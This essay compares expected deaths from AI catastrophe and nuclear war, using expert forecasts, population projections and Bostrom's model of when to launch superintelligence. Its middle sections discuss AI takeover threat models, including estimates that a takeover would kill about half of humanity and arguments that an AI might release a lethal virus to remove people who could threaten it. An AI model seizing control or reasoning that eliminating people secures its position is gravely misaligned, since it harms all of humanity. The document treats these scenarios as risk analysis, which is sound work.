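To get a single probability, we need to know how likely each scenario is. In 2025 the average expert predicted that in 2030, 23% of panelists would say the rapid scenario had come closest to the truth and 28% would choose the slow one. *Introducing LEAP the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* explains that the institute first presented such figures as probabilities and corrected the wording after readers objected, because a guess about other people's votes isn't quite a probability.

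If we treat the panel's weights as probabilities anyway, and assume that the risk with moderate progress is between 1% and 5%, the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050 is about 2–4%. The weights predate this year's shift toward earlier dates, so the panel's estimate now would probably be closer to the upper end.

Christiano's estimates are far higher. In the Hinton Lectures in November 2026, he warned of "a high risk of an AI takeover" within three years. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) reports that he put the risk at "something like a coin flip" if AI development continues as fast as possible. He hopes governments will slow development down, but thinks the risk would still be exceptionally high if they did. A week later he told Patel that the risk over the next year was closer to 10% than to 1%, and significantly above 10% if developers went ahead at full speed.

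These are forecasts of takeover, which Christiano defined as AI systems pursuing goals and "calling the shots" on Earth. Anyone who tried to stop them would be as helpless as one person trying to stop the US military. He thought it reasonably likely that many people would die during or soon after a takeover, but he did not estimate how many.

Christiano's figures imply a chance of takeover above 30% once superintelligence exists, if takeover requires superintelligence. At full speed, he gives about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year and a well over one-in-ten chance of takeover. The panel's median expert gives a 5% chance of mass death by 2050 even if AI matches the best humans by 2030. The estimates differ partly because a takeover might kill few people. But even if half of takeovers killed fewer than a tenth of humanity, Christiano's figures would imply about a 15%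 chance of mass death, three times the panel's.

Part of the disagreement is about whether people would get a warning and act on it. Some panelists expected smaller disasters to lead to protective rules before AI could kill a tenth of humanity. Christiano doubts that developers would notice things going wrong in time. He also thinks slowing down would put them at a disadvantage, because their security is too weak to stop rivals from stealing the technology. In his view, no current method has better than even odds of keeping superintelligence under control.

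The panel's other forecasts give some support to his side. The median expert put a 62% chance on AI causing at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage in a single event by 2050, and a 25% chance that such an event, if it happens, happens by 2031. Multiplying the two gives only about a 16% chance of such an event by 2031. If superintelligence arrives within three years, it may well come before any disaster that could prompt governments to act.

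Kokotajlo's view on takeover is close to Christiano's. He gives slightly better than even odds that companies will fully automate AI research in 2027, and thinks people will probably lose control within a couple of years unless companies slow down substantially. When Patel suggested that Kokotajlo expected AI to kill everyone, Kokotajlo replied that he did not think we would "probably all be dead in a couple years". Erdil's 10–20% is for the software feedback loop only. His estimate of the danger may also be lower because he and Kokotajlo disagreed about how well future AI systems would treat people and how reassuring it is that current ones mostly seem nice.

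Surveys of AI researchers also combine death with loss of control. A 2023 survey asked about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The 1,321 researchers who saw this wording gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). As with the nuclear survey, the mean is the better guide to expected deaths if all the answers deserve equal weight, but it must be reduced to exclude outcomes in which people are disempowered but survive.

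It isn't clear that typical experts have become more worried since then. The 2022 tournament's median expert put the chance of AI killing a tenth of humanity by 2100 at 12%, slightly above the 2026 panel's figure for rapid progress. The two groups contain different people, so the comparison may be weak evidence of whether anyone changed their mind. Christiano did change his mind, and *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he cited the hundreds of mathematical results that OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems had produced in about a month.

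### Why a takeover might leave survivors

The expected number of deaths from an AI takeover depends partly on the share of people it would kill. In his 2025 *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, guessed that a takeover would kill about half of the people now alive on average and had about a 25% chance of causing extinction. He called the notes "pretty low-effort" and the subject very speculative, but they set out the steps clearly enough for others to dispute them.

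He starts from a point that pessimists accept. If AI systems held all the power and had no reason to keep people alive, everyone would die, probably as a side effect of industry. Rapidly growing factories and power plants might boil the oceans or take apart the biosphere for materials.

But such systems would have to give up very little to keep people alive. They could move people into shelters, which Greenblatt thinks would probably delay the systems' expansion by less than a month. For a system planning to use the resources of billions of galaxies, that delay would put well under a billionth of those resources out of reach. Even a very weak motive to spare people might therefore be enough.

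Greenblatt gives an 85% chance that AI systems would have some motive to spare humans. They might pick up a little concern for people from their training. He also thinks that other beings who cared about humans, such as aliens the AI later met, might reward it for sparing them. He puts more weight on this second reason, which many readers will find hard to accept.

He gives a weak motive to spare people about a 20% chance of failing. The AI might be too impatient to wait a month. Several AI systems might be racing one another and unable to pause. Or an AI might never act on the motive, much as large organizations neglect easy tasks that are nobody's priority. Multiplying 85% by 80% gives roughly a 70% chance that the motive exists and is enough. After allowing for stronger motives and for AI systems that don't want to expand quickly, he puts the chance that industrial expansion kills a high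 fraction of people at 25%, including a 15% chance that it kills everyone.

The takeover itself could also kill people. Killing many people might make it more likely to succeed, and earlier failed attempts could kill many too. If expansion doesn't cause extinction, Greenblatt expects the takeover to kill about 25% of people on average, with a 5% chance of killing everyone. He adds a small chance that AI systems would actively want to kill people or alter them against their will.

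Combining these gives a 25% chance that a takeover causes extinction. In the other 75% of takeovers, about 35% of people die on average, which adds 26 percentage points and brings the expected share of people killed in a takeover to about half. About half of those expected deaths come from takeovers that leave survivors, which contradicts the view that AI would kill either everyone or no one.

His definition of death is unusually broad. It includes altering someone's mind so thoroughly that they become a different person, and copying a brain into a computer if the person would object even after thinking it over. A narrower definition would lower his estimate, though he thinks counting every copy made without consent as a death would barely change it.

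### Replies from people who expect nearly everyone to die

Greenblatt's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* was partly a response to the view in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Many replies to the notes on the forum LessWrong defended a similar view.

One objection is that caring slightly about people does not mean giving them a slight share of resources. A commenter who likes peaches far more than apples buys only peaches, rather than spending 1% of his fruit budget on apples. In the same way, an AI might prefer a universe with people in it, other things being equal, and still have a better use for every galaxy it would lose because of the delay. Even a billionth of the resources it could reach might be a whole galaxy.

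Greenblatt answered that he meant a kind of caring strong enough that the AI would actually give up the billionth. Humans often care this way. He thinks that even people who try to maximize overall good would mostly refuse to kill everyone on Earth for one more galaxy. The clarification is fair, but the dispute is now about whether training would produce that kind of caring. His critics think humans are a poor guide, because evolution shaped us to live with other people of roughly equal power.

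Others expect most of the deaths to come earlier, while the AI is still vulnerable. An AI only a little more capable than humanity could still be threatened by missiles, sabotage or a rival system. Once it had enough robots to maintain itself, it could remove those dangers all at once by releasing a lethal virus. An earlier post, *But why would the AI kill us?*, makes the same point by asking why an AI would leave "clever antagonists" behind it. A reply to that post put the chance that a takeover would kill billions closer to 50% than 99%.

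Greenblatt pointed out that human coups are often surprisingly bloodless, because mass killing provokes resistance. An AI steadily gaining power might also do better by not alarming anyone. But people who stage coups usually want a population to rule or need foreign buyers for their country's goods, and an AI with its own robots might need neither. Past coups are therefore weak evidence that an AI takeover would spare people, although the risk of provoking resistance could deter an AI from mass killing for a while.

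A reader on Redwood's site accepted most of Greenblatt's reasoning but gave no more than a 10–15% chance that the AI would care even a little. If we replace Greenblatt's 85% with 15% but keep the 20% chance that a weak motive fails, industrial expansion kills nearly everyone in 88% of takeovers. Including deaths from the takeover itself, the average share of people killed rises from half to about 90%.

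Greenblatt later became slightly more pessimistic and raised the chance that industrial expansion kills more than half of humanity to about 35%. That would put the average share killed somewhat above half. Nobody can test any of these numbers, but most of the disagreement is between 50% and 100%, a factor of two at most, while forecasts of how likely a catastrophe is differ by much more.

### Turning a takeover probability into expected deaths

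Christiano's 10% for the next year can serve as an example. If a takeover kills half of the people now alive,

10% × 50% × 8.2 billion = 410 million expected deaths

The average person would have a 5% chance of dying because of a takeover that begins in the next year. If the takeover killed 90% of people, expected deaths would rise to about 740 million. The table repeats the calculation for other forecasts.

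| Forecast | Chance of takeover | Expected deaths if half die | Expected deaths if 90% die |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano, next year | 10% | 410 million | 740 million |
| Christiano, next three years at full speed | 50% | 2.05 billion | 3.7 billion |
| Erdil's 15% for the software loop, with a 30% chance of takeover if it happens | 4.5% | 185 million | 330 million |

The last row combines the middle of Erdil's range for the next three years with the minimum danger that Christiano's figures imply, a combination neither man has endorsed. Even if one accepts Erdil's doubts about speed, the resulting toll is still very large, unless one also thinks that superintelligence would be much less dangerous than Christiano does.

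The panel's forecast needs a different calculation because it covers only catastrophes that kill more than a tenth of humanity. Its probability should be multiplied by the average toll of those catastrophes. Greenblatt's 50% would be the wrong figure to use if it included takeovers with few deaths. If the average toll were 50% of humanity, the panel's rough 2–4% chance by 2050 would give about 80–160 million expected deaths. At 10%, the lowest toll that qualifies, it would give 16–33 million.

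Even if a takeover happens within a year, the deaths might also come later. Greenblatt counts extinction up to 300 years after a takeover, by which time everyone now alive might have died of something else. Deaths from fighting or a virus would come quickly, but deaths from industrial expansion might take longer.

### AI disasters short of a takeover

AI could also kill large numbers of people without taking control. The most serious possibility is a pandemic that people engineer with AI's help. A released pathogen can spread by itself, so a small group could kill far more people with one than with conventional weapons, and AI might supply the expertise the group lacks. An AI system acting on its own might also release a pathogen in a failed attempt to seize power. Greenblatt notes that the more rogue systems there are, the more likely at least one of them would benefit from mass deaths.

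Whether a forecast includes such disasters depends on what its authors asked.

| Estimate | Would a pandemic made with AI's help count? |
|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute panel, 2026 | Possibly, if it killed more than 10% of people |
| Survey of AI researchers, 2023 | Only if it caused extinction or something similarly permanent |
| Christiano, 2026 | Only if AI systems ended up in control |
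| Greenblatt, 2025 | Only if it was part of a takeover that succeeded |

It is unclear which catastrophes the panel's answer covers, because the institute describes them both as "directly caused by AI" and as "AI-related". A pandemic that people designed with advice from an AI system fits the second description better than the first.

None of these estimates would include a pandemic that killed 5% of humanity and left people in charge. If AI added a 2% chance of such a pandemic by 2050 (an invented figure), that would mean 8.2 million expected deaths, as many as a 0.1% chance of extinction. A pandemic that killed 30% of people would add 49 million at the same probability. These numbers are small compared with Christiano's estimate, but the omission could matter a good deal to someone who thinks an AI takeover is very unlikely.

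It is also hard to decide which deaths to attribute to AI. If an engineered pandemic would have a 1% chance without AI and has a 3% chance with it, AI is responsible for only the extra 2 percentage points. The panel's members disagreed about how much of the risk to attribute to AI. Assuming rapid progress, the median expert gave a 15% chance by 2100 of a catastrophe from any cause killing more than 10% of people, and attributed about two-thirds of that risk to AI. Those who gave AI a higher share argued that it is becoming so involved in every route to catastrophe that a catastrophe without it is hard to imagine. Others thought the usual dangers remained mostly separate from AI. The comparison with nuclear war has the same problem, because deaths in a nuclear war set off by AI could be counted in both tolls.

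### Whether these forecasts mean anything

Skeptics object that all of these forecasts lack a base rate, a record of how often similar events have happened. Mandel (2023), in *Artificial General Intelligence, Existential Risk, and Human Risk Perception*, calls this an extreme case of the reference class problem. To estimate a probability from past cases, forecasters have to decide which cases are similar, and nothing closely resembles the arrival of machines more capable than people. The arguments therefore depend on loose analogies, which helps explain why estimates range so widely.

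Mandel's data also show that forecasters can be inconsistent. In July 2023, Metaculus users gave AI a 41% chance of being the cause if a global catastrophe happened, up from 20–30% before late 2022. They gave nuclear war 33%, biotechnology 27%, climate change 5% and nanotechnology 3%. The five chances add up to 109%, which is possible only if some catastrophes have more than one cause.

Who is asked and how the question is worded can also affect the results. Organizers of a public event on AI risk at Harvard asked their audience nearly the same question that the 2023 survey had asked AI researchers. The audience's average answer was 50.5%, compared with 16.2% for the researchers. People who attend such an event have often already decided that the risk is serious. *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, an opinion article in Scientific American, argued that the 2023 survey's questions encouraged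 alarming answers.

AI Impacts, the group behind the survey, replied in its *FAQ* that every respondent answered two questions about such outcomes, and that it used four wordings in all. Three wordings produced a median answer of 5%, and the fourth produced 10%. This is good evidence against the charge that one badly worded question produced the result. It doesn't show that researchers have stable views about AI's future in general, because the same survey found a gap of more than 69 years between their dates for full automation of labor and for machines that can do most jobs as well as people.

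*AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (Freitas-Groff, 2023) collects reference classes that could provide a starting base rate for a forecast, while accepting that superhuman AI is in a real sense unprecedented. The forecast depends largely on which class is chosen. New technologies have never killed a tenth of humanity, which suggests a low risk, but the spread of humans drove many other large animals to extinction, which suggests a high risk for any species that meets a more capable one.

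The lack of a base rate is a good reason to distrust precise numbers, but it doesn't make the risk small. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) argues that subjective estimates are worth using when no objective probability is available, since governments and donors have to set priorities. Large nuclear wars have no base rate either, but forecasters can reason from 81 years of experience with nuclear weapons, past crises and known arsenals, so an estimate for AI deserves less confidence than one for nuclear war.

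The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes an earlier project that brought skeptics together with people worried about AI. The two groups began about 20 percentage points apart on the chance of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, and neither moved much toward the other after discussion. Learning the answer to one of the most useful near-term questions they found would be expected to close the gap by only about one point.

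The two groups' forecasts were much closer over a thousand years. The skeptics gave a 30% chance, and the worried group 40%, that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or widespread misery in that time. These outcomes include more than death, so the forecasts aren't directly comparable with those for the shorter period. But they suggest that much of the disagreement is about timing, which matters a great deal if only people alive today count.

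## Which people and which years count

If a nuclear war in 2075 killed a billion people, about 400 million of them would be people alive today, and the rest would have been born between now and then. People who hold person-affecting views disagree about whether those later-born people count. If most of the danger from AI comes early, counting them raises the death toll of nuclear war much more than that of AI.

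### Presentism and its rivals

A presentist counts only the 400 million. Lewis, whose cost model appeared earlier, pointed out that presentism shortens the time horizon. The same cut in extinction risk would do less good by a presentist's standard if made ten years later, because some of the people who matter would have died and people born since would count for little. Presentists should therefore care most about dangers in the next few years.

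Another version counts anyone who will exist whatever we do. Lewis gives the example of a bomb with a thousand-year timer. A presentist has no objection to planting it, because nobody it kills is alive now, but on this other view it harms its victims. If humanity died out in a hundred years, this view would count the death of everyone alive then but give no weight to the later generations who never came to exist.

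A view that counts only people who will exist whatever we do would, taken strictly, count few more people than presentism does. Such people are hard to identify, because a person's existence depends on when their parents met and when they conceived a child. A policy large enough to prevent a nuclear war or slow down AI would change both for many couples, and after several decades hardly anyone born would have existed without the policy.

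Parfit called this difficulty the non-identity problem. According to *A non-identity dilemma for person-affecting views*, narrow person-affecting views permit us to create a person with a barely good life instead of a different person with a wonderful one. Philosophers long treated this as the most serious objection to such views. A growing number now accept this implication, while others have built "wide" views that avoid it. Someone with a wide view can care how people fare in 2075 even if today's choices determine who those people are, so it is natural for them to count everyone alive then.

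### How quickly the present population shrinks

The United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* projects that the world's population will peak at about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s. People alive today will make up a shrinking share of that population. The table gives rough estimates based on UN projections.

| Year | People alive today who are still alive | Share of today's people | Share of the world's population then |
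|---|---|---|---|
| 2045 | 7.0 billion | 85% | 74% |
| 2075 | 4.0 billion | 49% | 39% |
| 2100 | 1.4 billion | 17% | 14% |

About 62 million people die each year, which comes to 1.2 billion by the end of 2045. The yearly number will rise as the world ages, but some of the dead will be children not yet born. The United Nations projects 2.2 billion people aged 65 or older by the late 2070s, all of whom are alive now. Most of today's two billion children will also still be alive in 2075, at ages from about 50 to the early sixties.

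The estimate for 2100 is the least certain. *Extending WID Population Series* (Gomez-Carrera, Moshrif and colleagues, 2024) uses the UN projections to put the share of people aged 65 or older at 24% in 2100, or about 2.4 billion. Everyone alive today who survives to 2100 will be at least about 74, and excluding people aged 65 to 73 lowers the estimate to about 1.4 billion.

To see how this affects the comparison, suppose that there is a 0.25% chance of nuclear war each year, and that a war would kill a fifth of the people alive at the time. Suppose also that AI has a 3% chance of killing half of humanity, spread evenly over the years to 2045, with no risk after that. The yearly chance of war is the expert median for a nuclear catastrophe, and the other numbers are invented.

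| Who counts | AI, any cut-off | Nuclear war to 2045 | Nuclear war to 2075 | Nuclear war to 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People alive today | 115 million | 70 million | 155 million | 190 million |
| Everyone alive at the time | 135 million | 85 million | 235 million | 360 million |

AI causes more expected deaths than nuclear war if we count through 2045, but fewer if we count through 2075. This holds whether we count only people alive today or everyone alive at the time, though nuclear war's lead by 2100 is much larger if we count everyone.

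For a presentist, the expected toll of a steady risk can't exceed about 47 times the first year's toll, however far ahead we look, because the average person alive today will live for about another 47 years. Someone who counts everyone alive at the time has no such limit. On this count, if people go on living with nuclear weapons for centuries, the expected toll of nuclear war keeps growing, while a danger from AI that ended in 2045 adds nothing after that year.

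The result depends on the danger from AI coming early. The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel thought that AGI, if it arrives this century, would most likely arrive around 2050. In that case, much of the danger from AI would also come when fewer of the people alive today are still living.

### Deaths and years of life

One could also count years of life lost instead of deaths. Extinction would kill people of every age, and the average person would lose about 47 years. Lewis used 32.5 years and Bostrom 40. Both subtract a typical age from life expectancy at birth, which gives too low a figure because people already alive have survived the dangers of earlier ages.

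Famine usually kills small children and old people first, and these groups have opposite effects on the average years of life lost per death. If half of the victims were children with 70 years left and half were old people with 12, the average loss would be 41 years, not far from the figure for extinction. If a famine killed mostly children, the average loss would be up to one and a half times the figure for extinction, a small difference compared with the disagreement over how many people would starve.

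Which countries starve first has even less effect on the years lost per death. In Xia and colleagues' scenario of a 37 Tg war between India and Pakistan, most of the people without food are in China, Russia, Japan and the United States. These countries have older populations than India, but their people live longer than those in poor countries. Bostrom points out that poor countries' younger populations narrow the gap in average remaining years between rich and poor countries but don't close it. A famine that begins in northern countries would therefore take about as many years of life per death as one that struck everywhere.

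The date of the catastrophe matters more. People alive today who survive to 2045 will have about 35 years left on average, and those who survive to 2075 will have about 20. In the example above, nuclear war kills about 65% more of today's people than AI does by 2100, but takes only about 25% more years of life from them. Counting years of life instead of deaths therefore gives presentists more reason to focus on the dangers of the next two decades.

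### Bostrom's argument for launching

All of these counts treat AI only as a danger. Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* also counts what people alive today might gain from it. MacAskill had warned that people who care only about the present generation might want to speed up AI development, and Bostrom works out when that would make sense for them.

The simplest model in the paper offers a choice between launching superintelligence immediately and never launching it. Bostrom assumes that people have 40 years left on average without it. If the launch succeeds, medicine stops aging, and everyone keeps the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. That rate is about 0.07% a year, which implies an average of about 1,400 more years of life. If the launch fails, everyone dies at once. Let x be the chance of failure. Launching raises life expectancy if

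(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which means

x < 1 − 40 / 1,400 = 97.1%

Launching therefore gives the average person a longer expected life even if it would very likely kill everyone. Using 47 years instead of 40 would lower the threshold only to 96.6%.

The threshold is this high almost entirely because of the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the threshold would be 33%. It also falls sharply if people care less about the distant future. With a discount rate of 3% a year, 40 years of life count as about 18 and 1,400 years as about 33, so Bostrom's formulas give a threshold of 44%. If life after the launch were also twice as good as life now, the threshold would rise to about 72%.

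The model also leaves out the option of waiting. In a second model, Bostrom assumes that safety research lowers the chance of failure by a fixed proportion each year. Waiting a year costs about 2.5% of people their chance of a much longer life, because they die first. It is worth waiting until the chance of failure has fallen to

(m − n) / (m + r)

where m is the yearly death rate now (1/40), n is the death rate after a successful launch (1/1,400), and r is the rate at which the chance of failure declines. If that chance falls by 10% a year, r is about 0.105, and the best time to launch is when the chance has fallen to 18.6%. Starting from 50%, this takes 9.4 years. Starting from 20%, it takes eight months. Starting from 5%, it is best to launch immediately.

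Slow progress can justify longer waits if the danger is extreme. One entry in Bostrom's table is wrong. For a 95% chance of failure that falls by 1% a year, the table gives a best wait of 14.3 years, but the paper's formula gives about 31.

The most detailed models separate the years before AGI exists from any pause after it exists. Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest just after developers build AGI, because they can then study the system itself and use it to help with the research. He expects progress to slow after a year or two, once the easy gains have been made. In most of these models, the best plan is to reach AGI quickly and then pause for a few months or years before full deployment. With a 20% starting risk, the best pause ranges from none to 1.3 years across the eight scenarios. Safety tests improve the plan because developers can launch sooner if a system passes and later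 if it fails.

Bostrom adds that waiting could become more dangerous, for instance if AI nearly as capable as people raised the stakes between countries enough to start a major war. But nuclear war has little effect on these models at the risks discussed here. A 0.25% yearly chance of a war that kills a fifth of humanity gives the average person a 0.05% chance of dying in it each year, one-fiftieth of the 2.5% death rate Bostrom uses. Nearly all of the case for hurrying therefore comes from ordinary illness and old age.

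Bostrom does not recommend any policy on this basis. A badly designed pause might drive AI work into secret or military programs, or become permanent. An effective anti-aging treatment developed without superintelligence would justify a much longer wait, because fewer people would die in the meantime.

### Objections and replies

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström accuses Bostrom of setting up a way to avoid responsibility. Bostrom's paper argues for moving fast, and if anyone objects, he can say that he was only working out what follows from a person-affecting view. Readers on the forum LessWrong made the same complaint. Bostrom replied that he wouldn't defend this view as correct, but that it might be part of a more plausible set of values, and that it is useful to study one part at a time. In earlier papers, he had examined what follows if future generations count.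 He also admitted that people might well quote the new paper in the way his critics feared.

Häggström also objects that the models count people's well-being and mostly ignore their preferences. He doubts that the average person would accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 in exchange for living to 1,000. Commenters added that people want their children to have happy lives and the world not to end. Bostrom thinks concern for relatives roughly cancels out, since old people worry about their grandchildren and young people worry about their grandparents. That argument covers only relatives who are alive now. The models also leave out living people's preference that humanity continue.

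Even a little concern for the future would change the results substantially. One reader tested a case in which people would give up a tenth of their expected lifespan for the sake of all later generations. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, the best wait before launch would increase from 9 years to about 20, and the chance of extinction at launch would fall from 19% to about 6%.

The same reader compared Bostrom's gamble with a plan to kill 97% of people for certain so that the remaining 3% could live for 1,400 years. Both give the same expected years of life, and nearly everyone would find the plan horrible. The reader thought the gamble was even worse, because it would probably leave no survivors to rebuild. Bostrom replied that the simple model shows only that life expectancy would rise, and was not meant to show that a 97% risk is acceptable. He also thought there might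 be a moral difference between deliberately killing people and letting a technology develop, even if the numbers were the same.

That reply is fair, but the reader's comparison is still a good reason not to rely on averages alone. The same concern applies to expected deaths, because by that measure a 5% chance of extinction is as bad as the certain death of 5% of people.

The reader also suspected that following the models would delay the launch forever. If the advice this year is to wait three years, it might be the same next year, because the people alive then will also have about 40 years left. This doesn't happen in the second model, where the advice is to launch once the risk has fallen to a certain level. Each year of safety research brings the risk closer to that level, so the remaining wait gets shorter.

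Some readers asked why Bostrom had not estimated the chance of curing aging without superintelligence, or considered cryonics (preserving people at very low temperatures in the hope of reviving them later). Bostrom agreed that progress in either would make longer waits worthwhile, but he thought longevity research had been slow so far and few people would sign up for cryonics. The omission matters because a decent chance of curing aging without superintelligence would give younger people much more to lose from launching it early.

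Häggström's last objection is about consent. He thinks that requiring everyone on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, but that developers should at least have the support of a solid majority of the world's population. Bostrom's discussion of who gains strengthens this objection. If superintelligence would add 20 years to any life, a person with 6 years left would live longer on average at any risk below 77%. For a person with 60 years left, the threshold would be 25%. An average over the whole population can't determine how much danger the second person should face for the benefit of the first.

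### Reducing the danger from AI and delaying AI

A ranking by deaths can differ from a ranking by net years of life, because superintelligence could bring a cure for aging and nuclear war has no comparable benefit for the living. Suppose that launching superintelligence has a 10% chance of killing everyone and that nuclear war has a 5% chance of killing half of humanity. Expected deaths are then 820 million from AI and 205 million from nuclear war. If people have 40 years left on average, the danger from AI shortens the average person's expected life by 4 years and the danger from nuclear war shortens it by 1 year.

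On Bostrom's assumptions, however, a 90% chance of success is worth 1,224 extra years to the average person. Even if success added only 20 years, that chance would be worth 18 years, which is more than the expected loss of 4. Superintelligence therefore has the higher death toll but still leaves people better off on average, while nuclear war has no benefit to offset its deaths.

This comparison bears on whether to build superintelligence, but it gives no reason to neglect the 10% chance of failure. If the launch date stays the same, cutting that chance by one percentage point saves the average person 0.4 years of life when only ordinary lifespans count. On Bostrom's assumptions, which include much longer lives, the same cut saves 14 years, so safety research is 35 times as valuable.

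Counting the extra years people might live after superintelligence also makes preventing nuclear war more valuable, since anyone who dies in a war before superintelligence is launched loses the chance at those years. If the launch has a 90% chance of success, each person killed loses about 1,260 expected years instead of 40, or about 32 times as many. The two dangers therefore rank much the same as before for someone choosing which to reduce, as long as the choice doesn't affect when superintelligence arrives.

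Unlike safety research alone, delaying AI would itself result in deaths. At a 10% chance of failure, Bostrom's simple assumptions imply that a one-year delay is worthwhile only if it lowers that chance by more than about 2.2 percentage points. That threshold falls to about 0.6 points if success would add only 20 years to the average life, and to zero if it would add nothing.

Counting only deaths from AI makes delay look better than it is. Postponing an equally dangerous launch until 2075 would roughly halve the expected deaths from AI among people alive today, because about half of those people would already have died of something else.

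## The two death tolls calculated side by side

Forecasts of the two dangers are hard to compare when they come from different people with different events in mind. The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which supplied several earlier figures, comes closest to avoiding this problem. The Forecasting Research Institute recruited 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, who spent June to October making forecasts, debating them in teams and revising them. It paid bonuses for accuracy and for persuasive explanations. Nobody can soon check a forecast for 2100, so for dates after 2030 the institute rewarded people who correctly predicted the other participants' answers.

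### The same thresholds for both dangers

A catastrophe was an event in which nuclear weapons or AI killed more than 10% of humanity within five years. Extinction included any fall in the world's population below 5,000. The nuclear questions covered attacks by both states and terrorists. The table gives the median forecasts. The AI figures come from a summary that Rose Hadshar wrote with the institute.

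| Outcome | Superforecasters on nuclear weapons | Superforecasters on AI | Nuclear experts on nuclear weapons | AI experts on AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe by 2030 | 0.5% | 0.01% | 1% | 0.35% |
| Catastrophe by 2050 | 1.83% | 0.73% | 3.4% | 5% |
| Catastrophe by 2100 | 4% | 2.13% | 8% | 12% |
| Extinction by 2030 | 0.001% | 0.0001% | 0.02% | 0.02% |
| Extinction by 2050 | 0.01% | 0.03% | 0.12% | 1.1% |
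| Extinction by 2100 | 0.074% | 0.38% | 0.55% | 3% |

The superforecasters thought a nuclear catastrophe was more likely than an AI catastrophe at every date, but the difference shrank from fifty times as likely by 2030 to less than twice as likely by 2100. They thought AI was more likely than nuclear war to cause extinction by 2050 or 2100. The experts thought AI was more likely to cause either a catastrophe or extinction by both of those dates, but they agreed that a nuclear catastrophe was more likely by 2030.

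Only the superforecasters' columns compare the same people's views of both dangers. The expert columns compare 13 nuclear specialists with about 30 AI specialists, who may be more worried about everything. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that people who gave higher forecasts for AI also tended to give higher ones for nuclear weapons. Forecasts from experts outside the nuclear field, who presumably include many of the AI specialists, provide a partial check. They gave a 4% chance of a nuclear catastrophe by 2050, which is above the nuclear specialists' 3.4% but below the AI specialists' 5% for AI.

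The experts may not have been typical of their fields either. About 42% of them had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Commenters on the announcement also noted that about half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. People willing to spend months debating a global catastrophe may well have found it more plausible to begin with.

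### From the tournament's probabilities to deaths

To turn these forecasts into expected deaths, we need the average toll of a catastrophe that leaves survivors. Let C be the chance of a catastrophe, E the chance of extinction, and m the average share of humanity killed in a catastrophe short of extinction. Then

expected share of humanity killed = E + (C − E) × m

The participants gave C and E but not m, which must be at least 10%. If m is 30%, the superforecasters' nuclear forecast to 2050 implies expected deaths of 0.01% + 1.82% × 0.3, or about 0.56% of humanity. The next table repeats the calculation with a world population of 8.2 billion.

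| Average toll when there are survivors | Superforecasters: nuclear | Superforecasters: AI | Experts: nuclear | Experts: AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of humanity | 16 million | 8 million | 37 million | 122 million |
| 30% of humanity | 46 million | 20 million | 91 million | 186 million |
| 60% of humanity | 90 million | 37 million | 171 million | 282 million |

If the average toll is the same for both dangers, nuclear weapons cause about twice as many expected deaths as AI on the superforecasters' figures, while AI causes more on the experts' figures. The superforecasters' higher estimate of extinction from AI adds little to AI's toll, because a 0.03% chance of extinction amounts to only about 2.5 million expected deaths. Their nuclear forecast includes far more deaths from wars that don't cause extinction.

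Changing the assumed death tolls can reverse either result. If nuclear catastrophes with survivors killed 10% of humanity on average and AI catastrophes killed 60%, the superforecasters' figures would give 37 million expected deaths for AI and 16 million for nuclear weapons. If the two percentages were swapped, the experts' figures would give more expected deaths for nuclear weapons than for AI.

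Much of the uncertainty about the nuclear toll came from nuclear winter. Many participants thought that killing a tenth of humanity would take either a great many weapons aimed at cities or a severe winter. Some believed a war between India and Pakistan could cause such a winter, while others doubted that even a global war would. The Forecasting Research Institute noted that superforecasters and nuclear experts differed about twofold on catastrophe by 2100 but more than sevenfold on extinction, and suggested that their views differed less on how likely a war was than on how much harm a nuclear winter would do.

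Participants didn't always want to give the most funding to the larger danger. Both groups gave AI the largest share when asked how to divide an extra $10,000 or the time of 100 new researchers. The superforecasters put nuclear weapons first only when asked, after the tournament, how they would divide $50 billion in a world that spent nothing on any of these risks. Hadshar suggests they may have thought AI deserved less money in total than nuclear weapons but was more underfunded at the time.

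### How the AI forecasts have held up

The forecasts closed on October 31, 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compares those answers with the forecasts.

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters more than the experts. In July 2025, an AI system reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and the experts 8.6%. Across that question and three others about tests of AI systems' mathematics, knowledge and reading, the superforecasters gave what happened an average probability of 9.7%, and the experts 24.6%.

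This is a good reason to distrust the superforecasters' low AI figures for 2030 and 2050, since those depend on how soon powerful AI arrives, but it doesn't show that AI is dangerous once it arrives. The two groups were about equally accurate over all the resolved questions, and people with better short-run records did not hold noticeably different views on long-run risks. We therefore can't use the questions resolved so far to decide whose estimate of catastrophe to believe.

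In a survey after the tournament, the superforecasters' median estimate of extinction from AI by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1% when they assumed faster progress, with AGI arriving by 2070. The AI experts' estimate rose from 2% to 6%. Nobody asked either group the same question about catastrophes. Doubling the superforecasters' 2.13% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 would be enough to match their 4% for nuclear weapons. If it rose by the same factor as their extinction estimate, it would reach about 9%.

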